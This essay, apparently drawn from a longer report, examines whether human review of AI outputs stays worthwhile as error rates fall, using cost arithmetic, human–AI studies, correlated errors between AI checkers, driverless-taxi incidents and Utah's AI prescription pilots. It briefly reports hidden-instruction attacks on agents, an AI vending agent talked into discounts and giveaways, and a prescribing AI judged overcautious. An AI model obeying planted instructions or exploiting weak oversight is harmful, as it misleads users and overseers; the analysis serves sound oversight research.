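The table gives both measures of consistency for an agent attempting a single task that it can only pass or fail.

| Success rate per run | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence | Chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 3% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.60 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 95% |

As the success rate rises from 60% to 99%, the agent's outcome consistency increases, and so does its error-incoherence. Both can increase because outcome consistency is measured over every run, while error-incoherence describes only the error that remains. A user of the 99% agent sees far fewer failures, but each one is harder to predict because the agent nearly always succeeds at that task.

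### Will higher accuracy make agents consistent anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability, because a capable model is sure to be reliable only as its accuracy approaches 100%. They note that agents are far from that level on realistic tasks, and that developers keep introducing harder tests as models improve.

The objection deserves a little more credit, because an agent must be fairly consistent well before it is perfectly accurate. If its average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy and 0.25 at 75%, so an agent at those levels may be very erratic, but it rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

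But whether that is consistent enough depends on how often the task comes up. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure. On the other hand, someone brainstorming with a model would be annoyed to get the same ideas every time.

### Confidence as a warning

Scattered errors would be less of a problem if the agent's confidence showed which runs had gone wrong. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. They then paired every success with every failure and counted how often the agent had rated the success higher. An agent that rated its work at random would get half of the pairs right.

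Some of the overconfidence in older results may have come from errors in the tests. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 flawed airline tasks, the agents' confidence matched their results much better. If an agent confidently solved one of those tasks, it looked overconfident only because the answer key was wrong.

Recent models have generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on the corrected airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse at it than older ones. GAIA's tasks are more open-ended, and its scores for overall reliability have barely risen in two years. A recent model's confidence may now be a fair guide to how many of its GAIA answers are right, but it is no more useful than before for identifying which answers are right.

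## Is the case for human checks temporary?

Reviewing an AI system's work takes a person about the same time whether or not it contains an error. As errors become rarer, each hour of review prevents less harm, and review may eventually cost more than it saves. Some people conclude that human checks are temporary and that companies can drop them, task by task, as models improve, but whether they are right depends on more than the error rate.

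### When a check pays

A human check is a person's review of an AI output or action, with power to correct or stop it. What it saves depends on the AI's error rate (p), the share of errors the reviewer catches (d) and the loss from each error (L). Against that stand the cost of the review (c) and the harm from needless corrections, since a reviewer will wrongly overturn some share of the correct outputs (q) and cause a loss each time (M). On average, the check pays if

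p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·q·M

Suppose an AI system settles insurance claims and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors but also overturns 0.5% of the correct decisions. Each wrong final decision costs $1,000, and each review costs $5. The check then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $16 per claim and costs $5 + 0.98 × 0.005 × $1,000 = $9.90. The table shows what happens when the system improves and when more is at stake.

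| AI's error rate | Loss per error | Saved per claim | Cost per claim | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | $16.00 | $9.90 | Yes |
| 0.2% | $1,000 | $1.60 | $9.99 | No |
| 0.2% | $100,000 | $160.00 | $9.99 | Yes |

If each error costs $1,000, the check costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 1.24%. At an error rate of 0.2%, cheaper reviewers wouldn't make the check worthwhile, because it saves only $1.60 per claim and the reviewer's own mistakes cost about $5.

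So a falling error rate ends the case for a check only if the stakes stay the same. The stakes may rise, because a company that trusts a better system may also give it larger claims to settle. The condition also leaves out what a company learns from reviewing, which matters most when nobody yet knows p.

### Chess players, hotel reviews and birds

People who think human checks are temporary most often cite chess as a precedent. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which people play with computer help. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against rivals who included grandmasters with computers. For some years, then, people with engines could play better than engines alone. As the engines improved, a person who overruled one became much more likely to introduce a mistake than to remove one, so human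 corrections came to do more harm than good.

Researchers have found a similar pattern in other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Where the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54, and where people were stronger, adding AI raised it by 0.46.

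Two tasks from a single study show how this happens. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. For every 100 reviews, people must have changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In identifying birds, the same kind of AI advice was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the advice 90%, so they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

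Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and summarise 420 newer papers on generative AI. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates overlap, so this doesn't show that the problem is growing. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and may have missed some errors by the agents.

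These results are strong evidence against having a person remake every decision a better AI has made, but weaker evidence against a check for absurd errors. Over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis left the final decision to a person, who could overrule the AI on a hunch. A reviewer who steps in only when an output is plainly absurd would overturn far fewer correct ones. An AI that mistakes a fake hotel review for a real one hasn't made an absurd error, and most people can't recognise a fake. The experiments also measure average performance, so an error that ruins someone counts no more than any other.

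Some of the poor results may come from how researchers set up the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most studies overlooked ways of helping participants learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, humans and AI together tended to do better than either alone. Explanations without feedback were linked to worse results. These are only associations, but a real reviewer who hears about past mistakes may do better than a volunteer who gets no feedback.

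### Failures that someone is looking for

An opponent can push the error rate far above its ordinary level. Suppose the insurer's system errs on 0.2% of honest claims, and a fraudster discovers an irrelevant phrase that gets a false claim approved half the time. A thousand false claims containing the phrase would produce 500 errors, the same number the system would make on 250,000 honest claims. A clerk who read a few of the false claims would probably wonder why the phrase was there.

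The best argument that human checks will last is that people don't have to be more accurate than a model to catch its errors, as long as they make different mistakes. An amateur could have helped the Go program KataGo avoid the traps it fell into, even though KataGo would easily beat that amateur. If models' errors became more human-like, reviewers would know better where to look, but they would also be more likely to make the same mistakes.

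However, human checks depend on what the reviewer sees. Hidden instructions often leave no sign in an agent's reply, so a reviewer who reads only the replies will catch very little. A reviewer asked to approve the action itself, such as hiding an important email, has a better chance. But people fall for fraudulent emails too, so an attacker may find a request that both the agent and its user accept.

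### Reviewing some outputs and not others

A middle view is that people will stop reviewing everything but will still review random samples, outputs that trigger an alarm, and high-stakes actions, each for a different purpose.

An alarm can make human review worthwhile by picking out claims that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 0.2%. The alarm flags 5,000 claims, including 120 of the wrong ones. The error rate among flagged claims is 2.4%, above the break-even point of 1.24%, so reviewing them saves money even though reviewing all 100,000 would lose money. The other 80 errors still go through. This works only if the alarm picks out errors much better than chance, which the confidence ratings of recent agents don't always do.

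A random sample has the same error rate as the whole, so if checking every claim costs more than it saves by stopping errors, checking a sample does too. The insurer samples to learn the error rate and to notice if it rises. A sample of 10,000 claims would contain about 20 errors, which is enough to notice if the rate doubles, but it would probably miss a failure that affects one claim in a million.

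High-stakes decisions need review because L is large, but a company can also reduce L by limiting what the system may do. Schneier and Sanders recommend using decision-making AI systems only for applications that suit their abilities. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues left harm out of their overall reliability score. An average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1%.

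This mixed arrangement fits the arithmetic better than reviewing everything permanently or eventually reviewing nothing. But all three positions depend on assumptions about how well people review, and people get worse at reviewing as errors become rare.

### People miss what they seldom see

In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images like those from a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A company that measures d in a trial with plenty of errors will therefore overestimate how many its reviewers catch later, when errors are rarer.

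How much this matters depends on the stakes. With an error rate of 2% and a loss of $1,000 per error, the insurer's check is worth its cost only if the reviewer catches at least half of the errors, so a moderate lapse in attention could make it cost more than it saves. At 0.2% and $100,000, the check is worth its cost even if the reviewer catches only one error in 20. Keeping that reviewer would make financial sense, but it wouldn't make the system safe, because 19 of every 20 errors would still get through.

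A lapse in attention can be fatal when a person has to react at once. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, which any driver would sometimes expect. A safety driver was in the car to catch such errors, but she had been looking at her phone.

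Rare errors are therefore a reason to drop low-stakes checks, and also a reason not to rely on someone to watch a system that almost never fails. Alarms help reviewers stay attentive because they raise the share of reviewed items that are wrong. But 4,880 of the insurer's 5,000 alarms would be false, and reviewers might start dismissing them.

Airports deal with this by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images that screeners see. This gives the screeners something to find and shows how much they miss. An AI company could plant known kinds of errors among the outputs its reviewers see, such as a wrong total in an invoice, but it couldn't plant an absurd error that nobody has thought of.

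### Can a second AI do the checking?

Using a second model to check the first costs far less than using a person, and software doesn't get bored. But the second model helps only where it doesn't make the same mistake as the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

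*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its similarity measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike the kappa used for image classifiers. Part of the similarity may be harmless. Accurate models mostly miss hard questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong answer, and if an answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

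Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a second model also gets ten of those wrong. If the two give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they disagree on 14 of the first model's errors and agree on the other six. If the second model is also wrong on 30 questions that the first got right, a person would have 44 disagreements to settle, and the first model would be wrong in about a third of them. Reviewing those 44 is a much better use of a person's attention than checking all 1,000 answers to find 20 errors, but the reviewer would never see the six shared errors.

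Voting among models wastes some of this information. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Weak models presumably also lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

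An AI checker can also reject good work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A cheap, weak checker reviewing a strong model would therefore miss errors and raise q.

Shared errors are more dangerous when people try to exploit them, because attacks that fooled the most resistant agent in the hidden-instruction contest often worked on the others too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic's Claude model ran an office vending machine and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. In a later trial, with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's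 offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the machine, an order that a human manager would have questioned.

### How many error-free cases are enough?

A company that wants to stop checking has to show that errors have become rare. If the true error rate is 1 in N, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is

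(1 − 1/N)^n

If the error rate is 1 in N, the chance of seeing no errors in 3N cases is about 5%. So if the company sees no errors in about 3N cases, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in N. It needs about 300 cases to show a rate below 1 in 100, and about three million to show a rate below 1 in a million. If one error turns up, it needs about 4.7N cases instead.

The rule applies to all errors that occur, but a company can count only those its reviewers notice. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, then 3,000 cases without a noticed error show an error rate below about 1 in 800, not 1 in 1,000.

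Testing alone is an impractical way to show that the worst accidents are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this through flights alone would take three billion hours, or more than 300 years with 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop. Engineers therefore also analyse how each part can fail and add backups. Nobody can yet analyse a large neural network in comparable detail, so AI companies have to rely more on testing.

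The rule also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, which is no longer true once the company installs a new version of the model or gives it a different kind of task. An opponent also breaks this assumption by deliberately searching for cases unlike those in the test. KataGo's wins in ordinary games, however many, were no evidence of how it would handle traps. When a system faces opponents, the relevant evidence is how hard skilled people have tried to break it, and no simple formula converts their failed attempts into an error rate.

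### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis are the most visible case in which companies have removed a human check. The 3N rule also applies to the miles they drive. Kalra and Paddock calculated for the RAND Corporation in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers, who were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

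Waymo removed the drivers from its cars long before it had driven that far. Crashes that cause serious injury are more common than fatal ones, so it takes fewer miles to estimate their rate. In 2025, the company's researchers reported 85% fewer such crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than they would expect from human drivers in the same places.

The cars have nevertheless made strange errors. In December 2023, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, because the software misjudged which way the truck would go. A few minutes later, another Waymo taxi hit the same truck. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make that mistake one after the other, but both taxis ran the same software. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

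A taxi from another company, Cruise, made a much worse error in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Protesters in the city also discovered that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A human driver would have removed the cone.

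If Waymo's figures are right, putting a driver back in every car to prevent such errors would probably be a mistake. It would be very expensive, and the driver would have almost nothing to do for thousands of miles and then a second or two to react. The companies kept a more limited check, in which remote staff advise a car when it signals for help. This doesn't help when a car misreads the situation but detects no problem, because it sends no signal.

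### Prescriptions in Utah

Prescription renewals give a reviewer more time. State and federal law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A system from the company Doctronic asks patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

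The state limited the harm an error could cause. The system may only renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and may not change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The state published the contract as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It runs for 12 months, requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI, and lets either side end the pilot at any time.

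The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes how physicians' involvement shrinks in stages. Utah has since approved similar arrangements for other companies, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

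| Pilot | At first | Later | Finally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | A physician approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy | A physician reviews each one soon afterwards | Physicians review a random sample |
| Nolla Health, new prescriptions for acne creams and gels | A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance | A physician reviews the next 400 patients' each week, after the AI has sent them | A physician spot-checks at least 10% each month |
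| August AI, renewals | A prescriber reviews each refill before the patient gets it | Prescribers review refills only afterwards | No further stage described |

Review after the fact makes sense here because most errors can be reversed for a while. A physician who finds a mistaken renewal a few days later can call the patient, whereas a review after a collision comes too late to prevent it.

The number of reviewed cases looks small, however. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication before the AI acted alone. If they found no errors, the 3/N rule would show only that the error rate was below 1.2%. Nolla's first 100 patients, if also free of errors, could show a rate below 3%, and all 500 could show a rate below 0.6%. That may be enough for an acne cream that can cause redness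 and peeling, but it would not rule out an error rate that few patients would accept for a heart drug.

Physicians disagreed with some of the AI's decisions in the early results. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered this overcautious in 31% of them. So out of 100 requests, physicians found the AI too ready to renew about six or seven and too cautious with about nine. Too much caution can also harm patients if they run out of medicine while waiting.

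Physicians based these judgements on the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might not have known anything was missing and would then have agreed with the AI. The agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of such errors.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, and none rated above minor-to-moderate risk on a published scale. But outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but that conclusion is about honest patients. Physician groups worry that people with addictions might manipulate the system. Excluding controlled substances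 reduces the incentive to do so but doesn't make it impossible.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused on the grounds that a physician was still approving every renewal. That addresses concerns about the present stage but not the later ones. Utah eventually dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list and let the board choose a physician to oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. August AI needs written approval before it can reduce human oversight. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has brought in outside evaluators, so the evidence for removing a check need not come only from the company that would save money by removing it.

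### A legal duty that doesn't expire

Utah lets a company earn an exemption from most human review. The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach for systems it classes as high-risk, which include safety components of some regulated products and systems used in areas such as education and the administration of justice. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The law also accounts for possible lapses in attention by requiring that they be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much.

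The duty applies however low the error rate is. The oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the way people use it, so a person doesn't have to approve every output. A company could comply by combining alarms, spot checks and human approval for serious actions. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

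The EU has delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as education, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the rules suit AI agents. Many agents won't count as high-risk, and the Act rests on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent, however, can plan, use new tools and change course over a long series of actions. It may also act too fast for a person to follow. An overseer with a stop button can then end a run that is going wrong but can't prevent the first harmful action, unless the developer has made the agent wait for approval before doing anything hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.
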